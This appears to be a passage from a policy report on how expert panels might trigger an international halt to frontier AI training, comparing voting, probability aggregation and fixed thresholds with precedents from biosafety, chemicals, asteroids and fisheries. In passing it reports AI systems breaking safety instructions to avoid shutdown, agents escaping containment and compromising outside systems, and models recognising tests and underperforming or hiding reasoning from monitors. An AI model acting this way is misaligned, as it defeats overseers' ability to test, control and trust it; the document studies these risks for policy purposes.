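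Other critics question the panel's independence. The report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker, Dignum and their colleagues note that it gives no amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests, but add that this is not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the United Nations had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI requires its members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

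These answers do not let outsiders check the members' interests. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because a company might want a panel to play down the dangers of its products or to exaggerate how powerful they are. The stakes would be much higher if a finding could halt training. A member who worked for one AI company could be voting on evidence about a competitor, and a halt would affect both companies.

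The two AI panels are also not fully independent of each other. Bengio leads both, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent panels would be.

### Agreement about mirror life

Scientists can sometimes agree about a catastrophic danger that nobody has observed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, while DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought doing so was probably at least a decade away.

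They feared that immune systems, which recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, would often fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough nutrients, it might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The authors concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some had started out sceptical of the danger, and one, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

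Several things made it easier to agree about mirror life than about AI. The argument depended on well-established biochemistry, and a long technical report examined each step separately. Researchers could also test some steps safely with individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. The authors did not have to agree on a probability, because they placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to make a mirror organism. Stopping also disrupted little, since no company was selling mirror bacteria and chemists could go on making mirror molecules for possible use as drugs. A halt to frontier AI training would stop work in which companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars.

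All 38 authors also chose to sign, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than it would be from a panel whose members were appointed before anyone knew the conclusion. Later responses in 2025 were broadly supportive but not uniform. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that this research should continue and that mirror organisms were still a distant prospect. These positions are compatible, since the original authors also wanted to protect work on molecules, but a treaty would have to define where that work ends and an attempt to build an organism begins.

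### Whether such findings could start a halt

The AI panels have been most definite about what systems have done, and least definite about what a halt decision would need.

| Question | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations, July 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What have people observed? | Models recognise tests and exploit loopholes | In laboratories, systems broke safety instructions to avoid shutdown | Agents compromised systems at two companies |
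| How could it lead to harm? | Capability, propensity and opportunity combine | Deceptive systems could defeat testing and oversight | A misaligned goal, capability and a permissive environment combine |
| How likely is catastrophe? | Experts disagree | It "may" happen | No estimate |
| Should training stop? | No recommendation | No recommendation | No recommendation |

Whether these findings would trigger a halt depends on how a treaty words its condition. If the treaty required a finding that AI would probably cause a catastrophe, or even that the chance exceeded 5%, none of the three documents would meet the condition. Such a treaty would not have triggered a halt by the end of summer 2026, although by September the panel was warning that safeguards were unravelling.

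Suppose the treaty required a halt if the panel found that AI agents, without a human directing each step, had bypassed their developer's controls and compromised another organisation's systems. The September brief would meet that condition without the panel having to agree about extinction. But many governments would think a worldwide halt excessive after an intrusion that people had stopped, especially if they thought better network security would prevent another. They might refuse to sign, or insist on a condition so severe that it would be met too late.

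A treaty could also reverse the burden of proof, as the mirror-life paper did, and allow frontier training only if the panel found that reliable methods of control existed. The panel's statement in July that such methods are lacking would be enough to keep training stopped. But the halt would begin on the day the treaty entered into force. Governments that want a dormant clause because they are not yet ready to stop would not accept this, and governments willing to stop immediately would have little use for such a clause.

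Members would also have more reason to argue over definitions once a finding could start a halt. In July they could accept that reliable control methods were lacking without asking how reliable a method had to be, or which systems counted as highly autonomous. Governments could reduce this problem by defining these terms in the treaty, before an incident gives anyone a reason to prefer a certain wording.

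## The view that a divided panel should report votes or probabilities

The United Nations panel called its agreement "broad" without telling governments how many of its 40 members shared it. Advocates of reporting votes would have a panel publish that number. If 25 experts think a system could escape its developer's control and 15 do not, the panel would report 25 to 15 and publish each side's reasons. The treaty would specify the majority needed for a halt.

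Voting removes each member's veto. A member who disagrees can write a dissent note but can't block the text. The majority can also make a stronger statement, because it no longer needs to add a "may" to get every member to agree. Probabilities show the division in more detail. Two members who both vote that the risk is serious might put it at 2% and 50%, and a government deciding whether to call a halt would want to know that.

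### Cancer, pesticides and bird flu

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, invites scientists to judge whether a substance or activity can cause cancer. They review studies of people, animals and biological mechanisms, then classify the substance or activity as carcinogenic, probably carcinogenic, possibly carcinogenic or not classifiable. They try to agree, but a majority can decide if they fail. In 2011 about thirty scientists classified the radio waves that mobile phones emit as possibly carcinogenic. IARC reported that a large majority supported this, but did not give a count. It also reported that a few members thought the evidence from studies of people was inadequate, partly because brain tumours had not become more common as phone use spread.

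IARC classifies things by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause, which is why processed meat is in the same group as tobacco. An AI panel could similarly vote on the strength of the evidence that a system can evade control. That would be easier than voting on the chance of catastrophe, but governments would still have to estimate that chance themselves.

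The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, comes closer to a halt trigger. Its review committee of 31 experts recommends which chemicals countries should stop making. The committee first checks whether a chemical persists, accumulates in living things, travels far and is toxic. It then judges whether the likely harm warrants global action, and after that compares possible controls. Members must seek consensus, but as a last resort two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt a recommendation. The treaty's parties make the final decision.

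The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee needed votes at three successive meetings to move the insecticide endosulfan forward. In 2008, 24 of 28 members voted that it met the screening criteria, while India and China refused to vote, according to Down To Earth's *But noose tightens*. In 2009 the committee voted to go on to the last stage, although its decision, *POPRC-5/5*, described the information on harm to human health as "not fully conclusive". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-6)* (2010) reports that India then asked the committee to stop work on endosulfan until it had dealt with India's objections, and Costa Rica called for a vote. The members approved holding a vote by 17 to 2, with ten abstentions, and then recommended a ban with exemptions by 24 to 0, with five abstentions.

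The tally understates the opposition, because nobody voted against the ban even though India had objected to it in dissent notes. The committee's 2009 report included only a shortened version of that year's note. In 2011 the parties made endosulfan the 22nd chemical on the treaty's lists, with exemptions for certain pests on crops such as tea, mango and rice, according to The Hindu.

A committee that has the right to vote can still deadlock if its members are reluctant to use it. At the same 2010 meeting, the committee could not agree on what to do about short-chained chlorinated paraffins, industrial chemicals that had already divided it at three meetings. The chair pressed for consensus either to accept the risk assessment or to set the chemicals aside. Members postponed the question for two years instead of voting, and the parties did not list the chemicals until 2017.

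The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, faced a decision more like an AI panel's, because it concerned a disaster that had not happened. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The board had to weigh the public health value of publishing the work against the chance that someone would use it to cause a pandemic. It first recommended leaving out key details. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* notes that this advice was not binding, but the two journals held the papers back.

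After the teams revised their papers and presented more data, the board met again in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. It also gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought Fouchier's mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the altered virus seemed as dangerous as the original strain and that the paper would help someone misuse it in the near term. They also doubted that health officials could make much use of the mutations soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently.

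Governments could learn much more from this than from the vote count. The two sides had read the same manuscript but disagreed about the properties of the virus, which further experiments could test, and about how to balance risks and benefits. The majority was exactly two-thirds, so under a treaty that required that share, one member of the majority changing sides would have reversed the outcome.

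Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that one of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that the agenda and speakers had been "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Amy Patterson of the National Institutes of Health denied this, replying that members had received a draft agenda a week earlier and that staff had found no comments on it from Osterholm, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre, though it published both sides.

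### The qualified alert in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The panel can hold a formal vote on whether to raise an alarm about AI by sending the office a "qualified alert".

The conditions for an alert are fairly easy to meet. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs only a reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities needed for the second condition if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The alert must describe the relevant facts and give the panel's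 reasons.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of all 60 panel members for an alert, so at least 31 must support it and an absence has the same effect as a no. A request for information from a developer needs the support of only a third of the members, or 20. This lower threshold is sensible because it lets a minority that suspects a danger ask for the records it needs to persuade the others. But the AI Office can refuse the request, and the regulation does not require the panel to publish its vote on an alert or the minority's reasons.

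Once the office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. If the office proceeds, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and request safety measures. It can also impose fines and remove a model from the market. A panel vote does not automatically stop anything, and an alert concerns a particular model, not frontier training as a whole.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models still in a laboratory. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that the case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If it does not, a panel might be able to warn about a released model but not about a more capable one still in development.

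In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its scientific panel during the year before it gained full investigative powers in August 2026, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so no panel could vote on an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

The panel's first large task was the loss-of-control incidents of 2026. The European Commission convened a special meeting about them on 9 October, and panel members then helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment and describe what they had changed as a result. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports this work but mentions no qualified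 alert. An alert may have seemed unnecessary because the office was already questioning the companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which outside groups urged European leaders to follow the questions with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market.

### Two-thirds of states, not of scientists

While governments were still negotiating the form of the United Nations panel, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a way for the panel to issue reports without unanimity. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft an annual report. A council of 40 member states would then try to approve it by consensus and, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote.

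Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds vote, or 27 states. The proposal departs from the climate panel's reliance on consensus because an annual report on a fast-moving subject leaves less time to negotiate. Governments would still have considerable power, since 14 states voting together could stop the council from approving the report.

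The experts would produce the annual report by consensus. Morse and colleagues expect this to be manageable because the report would include "all credible positions on an issue". A government would then see the range of opinion, but not how many experts held each position. Someone would also have to decide which positions were credible, and some well-known people put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0% while others put it at almost 100%.

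A halt clause that relied on the council's vote would depend on how many governments accepted the report, not on how many scientists believed the danger was real. Both matter to a treaty, but they can differ. Forty governments might endorse a report whose authors were evenly split, or add footnotes objecting to one on which its authors all agreed. The United Nations chose a panel without such a council, so nobody has tried this arrangement for AI.

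### Two ways to collect probabilities

In expert elicitation, participants usually study the same evidence and give probabilities in answer to precisely worded questions. An analyst then combines the probabilities. Methods differ mainly in how much weight they give each expert.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high values that they judge the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

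The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst calculates 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*), where *N* is the number of questions, *sᵢ* is the share of true answers that fell in each of the expert's four intervals and *pᵢ* is the expected share (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The analyst then compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the true answers to 20 questions fall 3, 7, 7 and 3 across the intervals, the expert scores about 0.10. If they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, so that half are outside the expert's stated ranges, the score is about 0.0001.

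Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, since someone could stay calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Experts who fall below a cut-off for calibration get no weight, though their answers remain on record. The result is a weighted average of the other experts' distributions. Researchers have used the method on volcanoes, nuclear accidents and disease, and in the survey of ice-sheet experts behind the climate panel's low-confidence sea-level case in 2021. When analysts have held back some test questions to check the method, the weighted average has usually done better than a simple one.

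In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States, one for the regulator and one for the power industry. At many sites, their median estimates were similar but their means were far apart. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) concluded that much of the difference came from how the studies had handled their experts. One expert's unusual model had strongly affected the mean in the regulator's study.

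SSHAC's 1997 procedure separates two jobs that experts often mix. Proponents argue for particular models at workshops. Evaluators question the proponents, set aside their own preferred models and give each defensible alternative a weight. They arrange the alternatives in a logic tree, in which each branch is a different answer to a technical question. Separate reviewers follow the work from the start. The result is a set of hazard curves that represents the centre, body and range of defensible views, so evaluators do not have to choose one model as correct.

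SSHAC also distinguished several kinds of agreement among experts. They might all believe the same model, or all give the same probabilities. Or they might agree only that a combined distribution fairly represents the views of their own group or of the wider scientific community. The procedure aims for this more limited agreement. An AI panel member who put the risk at 0.1% could sign a statement that informed opinion ranges from 0.1% to 30%, with specified weights across that range, without changing their own estimate.

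An AI panel could build its tree from the three conditions for loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity. Suppose one branch gives a probability of one in eight and another one in a thousand, as in the earlier illustration. If evaluators weight them equally, the mean is about 6.3%, but readers can also see the two estimates behind it, neither of which is close to 6.3%. Choosing the weights would be harder than in seismology, where evaluators can compare models' predictions about frequent small tremors with records. Evaluators of AI risk would have much less to check their assumptions against.

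### One panel, several answers

A halt trigger usually needs a single result, and that result can depend on how the panel combines its members' answers. Suppose that, on a panel of 40, 15 members put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, 15 at 5% and 10 at 30%, and that a treaty requires a halt if the panel's estimate is at least 5%.

| Way of combining the answers | Result | Does it trigger a halt? |
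|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.4% | Yes |
| Median | 5% | Yes, but only just |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | No |

The median is the midpoint when the estimates are in order, here between those of the 20th and 21st members. Taking the geometric mean of odds means first converting each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 1/999, 1/19 and 3/7 for the three groups. The 40th root of the product of all 40 members' odds is about 1/50, which converts back to a probability of about 2%.

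There are reasonable arguments for each formula. If the three groups hold rival theories and a government thinks each member is equally likely to be right, it should use the mean, because a one-in-four chance that the risk is 30% accounts for most of the expected loss. If the members are making noisy estimates from mostly the same evidence, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense, and it has often done well in forecasting research. The median suits a government that wants to limit the influence of a few extreme answers. The American nuclear regulator's 1997 guidance on earthquake hazard used the median, but guidance it issued ten years later used the mean.

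The mean and the median also give power to different members. Ten people account for about four-fifths of the mean in this example. If they lowered their estimates from 30% to 10%, the mean would fall to 4.4% and would not trigger the halt, while the median would stay at 5%. If instead six members of the middle group moved to 0.1%, the median would drop to 0.1%, while the mean would still be 8.7%.

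Members who know the formula could exploit it. Under the mean, someone who raises an estimate from 5% to 100% adds 2.4 percentage points to the panel's result, while a sceptic who lowers one from 0.1% to zero subtracts almost nothing. Under the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of zero makes the panel's result zero, which restores the single-member veto that reporting probabilities was supposed to remove. A treaty that used this formula would need to set a minimum answer above zero, and the choice of minimum would affect the result. The median is the hardest to manipulate, because moving an estimate further away from it doesn't change it.

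The panel could vote instead. Of the 40 members, 25 would agree that the chance of catastrophe is at least 1%, and the same 25 would agree that it is at least 5%. That is a simple majority but two votes short of the 27 needed for two-thirds. Only ten would agree that the chance is *more than* 5%, so that finding would fail under either rule. Treaty drafters could easily treat "at least" and "more than" as interchangeable.

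Publishing all 40 estimates would let governments see these differences, but they would still have to choose a formula. They would need to write the formula into the treaty before they knew the estimates, because afterwards each government could pick the one that gave the answer it wanted.

### What could go wrong with the numbers

Critics of voting object that it lets whoever picks the members influence the result. On the imaginary panel, replacing two sceptics with two people who put the risk at 5% would produce the 27 votes needed for a two-thirds finding, even though nothing about AI had changed. This is a serious weakness, but panels that work by consensus share it. A government that wants to block a finding needs only one determined ally on a consensus panel, compared with 14 under a two-thirds rule. However, voting does make it easier to manufacture a finding by appointing allies.

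Bias can also enter unintentionally. For its AI panel, the European Commission sought experts in subjects such as risk assessment, misuse and cyberattacks. The surveys of experts suggest that such people may be more worried than AI researchers in general. The Commission also excludes anyone who works for an AI developer, which removes a conflict of interest but also some of the people who know the newest models best. Bengio sits on this panel too, so its votes would not be fully independent of the other AI panels' findings.

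Choosing members at random from a large pool of qualified people would make a panel harder to pack, though someone would still decide who qualifies. To address Osterholm's complaint, the panel could also let members in the minority invite some of the speakers.

Cooke's method, which weights panel members by their test results, may not solve the problem of appointments, because the test questions would have to concern things that people can check soon, such as next year's benchmark scores or the number of security incidents. Someone can be good at forecasting those and still have no special insight into whether a much more capable system would escape control. The method works best when the test resembles the real question, but there have been no AI catastrophes to base test questions on.

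The weights could also concentrate power in very few people. Suppose only five of the 40 members received any weight after the test, and all five counted equally. If three were from the 0.1% group and two from the 30% group, the panel's estimate would be about 12%. If four were from the 0.1% group and one from the 5% group, it would be about 1%. A few test questions about benchmarks could therefore determine whether the world stopped training frontier AI. An AI panel would do better to publish both weighted and unweighted results but count only the unweighted result towards a halt, at least until the panel had a long record of members' forecasts.

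Numbers can also look more exact than they are, which was part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using them in policy. The mean of 9.4% in the example is an average of three round guesses. Vote counts can mislead in the same way, because a result of 25 to 15 does not show whether the 25 were nearly certain or had barely made up their minds. A panel that votes should therefore also ask members how confident they are.

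Panels can reduce false precision by rounding their results and reporting ranges. This works well in an assessment that governments only read. It is harder to use with a trigger, because a range of 2% to 9% includes values on both sides of a 5% threshold, and the treaty would still have to specify whether training stops.

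## The view that a halt should follow thresholds fixed in advance

A panel that estimates the chance of catastrophe has to repeat the argument about that number every time it reports. Advocates of threshold-based reporting would have governments settle the argument once, while drafting the treaty. The parties would choose something measurable, such as the computation used to train a model, and agree on the value at which training must stop. The panel would then measure it and report whether it had reached that value, so members who disagree about the risk of human extinction could still sign the report.

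Setting the threshold in advance also protects the panel from having to decide how alarming a new result is while a company waits to hear whether it may finish a costly training run. Astronomers and fishery managers already use thresholds in roughly this way.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space agencies in 28 countries. It warns governments, through the United Nations, when an asteroid more than about 10 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth. The rule dates from 2017 or earlier, according to IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), but the network first had to use it in January 2025.

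A telescope in Chile had discovered 2024 YR4 a month before. According to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, three centres, one run by NASA and two in Europe, independently calculated the chance of an impact in 2032. Their first results, around 0.05%, were within 20% of one another, but the difference was enough to put the asteroid at level 1 on a standard hazard scale by the European calculations and at level 0 by NASA's. In the second half of January their estimates were 0.5%, 0.89% and 0.99%. The centres discussed which observations to trust but kept their own methods. On 27 January all three agreed that the chance had passed 1%, and two days later the network issued its first formal warning, with the chance at 1.3%.

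The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, was below 1% by 21 February and had fallen to 0.004% by 23 February, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). An estimate can rise and fall like this without anyone making a mistake, because astronomers start with a wide band of places where the asteroid might pass, and new observations narrow it. As The Planetary Society's *Should you be worried about Asteroid 2024 YR4?* explains, the odds go up as long as Earth is inside the shrinking band. If Earth covers a hundredth of the band, the chance of impact is about 1%. If the band shrinks to a third of its width and Earth is still inside, the chance is about 3%. If the band then shrinks further and no longer includes Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

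Crossing the 1% threshold led only to official letters, time on large telescopes and a lot of news coverage. According to notes from IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), the network would notify governments again if the chance rose above 10%, the agreed level for planning on the ground, or fell back below 1%. A separate group of space agencies judged that it was too early to start work on a response. An AI treaty that required a halt at its first threshold would begin with its most disruptive step, whereas the astronomers began with their least disruptive one.

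The astronomers also agreed about gravity, and they learned more about the same asteroid from each new observation. AI experts have no equally trusted way to turn a test result into a probability of catastrophe. They would also find it harder to issue an all-clear. Better data can show that an asteroid will miss Earth, but the amount of computation used to build a model never falls, and further testing more often reveals new abilities than rules out those found earlier.

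### Catch limits that fall with the stock

Many fisheries have a harvest control rule, a formula that turns an estimate of the fish stock into a catch limit. For Pacific sardine off the American West Coast, managers subtract 150,000 tonnes from the estimated stock, then multiply the remainder by a harvest fraction and by the share of the stock assumed to be in American waters. With a stock of 400,000 tonnes, a fraction of 15% and an American share of 87%, boats may catch about 32,600 tonnes. The main fishery closes if the estimate is 150,000 tonnes or less. In 2015 scientists estimated the stock at about 97,000 tonnes, and managers closed the main fishery, which was still closed ten years later.

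The managers did not first have to establish whether fishing or changes in the ocean had caused the decline. But fishermen disputed the measurement instead, complaining that survey ships could not work in shallow water near the coast, where they themselves were seeing plenty of sardines.

A badly chosen measure can be worse than a disputed one. In the 1980s, scientists overestimated the cod stock off Newfoundland, partly because boats kept catching cod at a high rate. The remaining fish had gathered in fewer places, and better-equipped boats could still find them. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. A threshold based on the catch rate would not have been crossed until very late.

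Fishery scientists can reduce such risks by testing a rule before anyone adopts it. They simulate many possible fish populations, add errors to the surveys and see how often the stock collapses under the rule. They can do this because they have decades of catch records and many past collapses to learn from. The sardine formula also lowers the catch limit steadily as the stock approaches the cut-off. An AI treaty could likewise slow training in stages before stopping it, so that a small measurement error would do less harm.

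### Candidate lines for AI

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to count for a threshold. A common estimate is 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) × the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 4.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. Inspectors can check the figure against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

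Tests for dangerous capabilities measure something closer to the harm itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with access to a model and some without. Testers then compare the two groups' success rates. A treaty could set its threshold at a certain increase in the success rate.

METR measures a model's autonomy by its time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit the curve *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*). Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. A treaty might set the threshold at a horizon of one working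 month.

Many people worry most about AI that speeds up AI research, because each system could then help build a stronger one before outsiders had examined the last. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of this research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents that do it, and how a company divides its computing power. A threshold could also be based on the speed of development. AP (2026) reported an outside analysis in November which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic would therefore already have reached a threshold set at a doubling of pace.

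Incidents are the easiest evidence to explain to the public. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, offers a possible threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the possibility that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Under a treaty that required an incident of that size, countries would at least be halting in response to something that had happened. But the first incident could be much larger, and a lower threshold, such as any escape from a developer's controls, would revive the argument over definitions that followed the break-in at Hugging Face.

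### What happens now when a developer crosses a line

| Line | Who set it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations in training | European Union | Developer notifies the Commission, assesses and reduces risks, and reports serious incidents |
| 10²⁶ operations in training | California | Developer publishes safety information and reports critical incidents |
| Serious help with biological weapons and similar capabilities | Individual companies | Company adds safeguards, usually before release |
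| 10²⁴ operations in training | Draft treaty on superintelligence | Training would be illegal |

Only the draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, attaches a ban to its compute threshold. A developer can try to rebut the presumption that the European threshold creates, and the European Commission can change that threshold as technology changes. Legislators chose compute largely because a developer knows how much a model will use before training ends, while most capabilities become clear only afterwards.

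Company safety frameworks are if-then promises that require certain protections once a model reaches a capability the company has described in advance. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Several of them released models that year with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, without concluding that the model had definitely crossed its threshold. Companies have therefore sometimes acted when they could not show that a model was clearly below a threshold. This is a useful precedent for a treaty, although the action was to add protections to a product that stayed on sale.

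Companies also write their own exceptions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Proposals for international red lines have multiplied since 2025. That September, Ressa, who later became co-chair of the United Nations panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. More than 200 prominent signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits, for example on AI control over nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission. A month later, a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. By early December 2026, governments had agreed to neither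 the red lines nor the ban.

Both campaigns attracted people with very different views of AI, which suggests that they could agree on limits. But the campaigns describe forbidden outcomes in words rather than as measurable thresholds. To use "copies itself without permission" as a trigger, a treaty would have to specify the test network, how much help testers may give, how many successes are needed and who runs the test. Under the statement on superintelligence, the judgment of safety would still depend on a consensus of scientists.

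### How much a panel could see in time

A threshold helps only if tests can still measure AI systems as they approach it, and tests for advanced AI quickly become too easy. An Anthropic essay reposted by 53AI describes a benchmark on reproducing research results, on which AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. The essay also cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. If a treaty had set its threshold at 40 hours, a panel using those tasks could not have determined whether the model had crossed it. In their latest results, published in November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

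Harder tasks would help, but they take people weeks to write and to attempt, and a panel would need to prepare them before the models were ready.

Models that recognise tests cause a different problem, because they may hold back. A high score would still prove an ability, but a low one would prove little. Righetti's rule of thumb, that a model which fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, therefore holds only if the model was trying. A treaty could treat a low score as inconclusive unless testers had separate evidence that the model was doing its best. That evidence often comes from the model's written reasoning, which developers monitor for signs of deception, but models may come to reveal less of their thinking there. A panel would then have to call more low scores inconclusive.

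Much of the best evidence on AI research stays inside the companies. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An assessment panel could work under the same terms and report whether a threshold had been crossed, but governments would have to take the finding on trust. A government might refuse to do so if a halt would deprive it of its leading company's next model.

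Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would address the problem of access better than publication could, but it would depend on the company's permission unless a treaty required it. The United Nations panel describes the institutions that would carry out independent assessments as still "embryonic".

When tests can't settle the question, companies rely on judgement. Anthropic had partly relied on asking its own staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the company's safety case for a new model in February 2026. He agreed with the decision to release it but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for the next one. A staff survey is a form of expert elicitation in which all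 the experts work for one company with a stake in the result. A treaty that started with a measurable threshold could also end up depending on this kind of judgement.

### Compute, loss and algorithmic progress

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, which weakens it as a threshold even though it had seemed the measure least open to these problems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same capabilities. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so it would fall below a threshold fixed at 10²⁶.

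Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI did more of the research. He added that a 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If so, the incident is a real example of a missed alarm, caused by a threshold that legislators had chosen only the year before.

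backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew the worrying conclusion for treaties that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips: smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter pointed out that "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more. A compute line might therefore still catch the leader, at least for a while, but not those who follow a year later with better methods.

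OpenAI's chief scientist had just proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare how well their models predict text at the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures this as the average of −ln *p* over a test set, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki suggests common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but does not know which ones.

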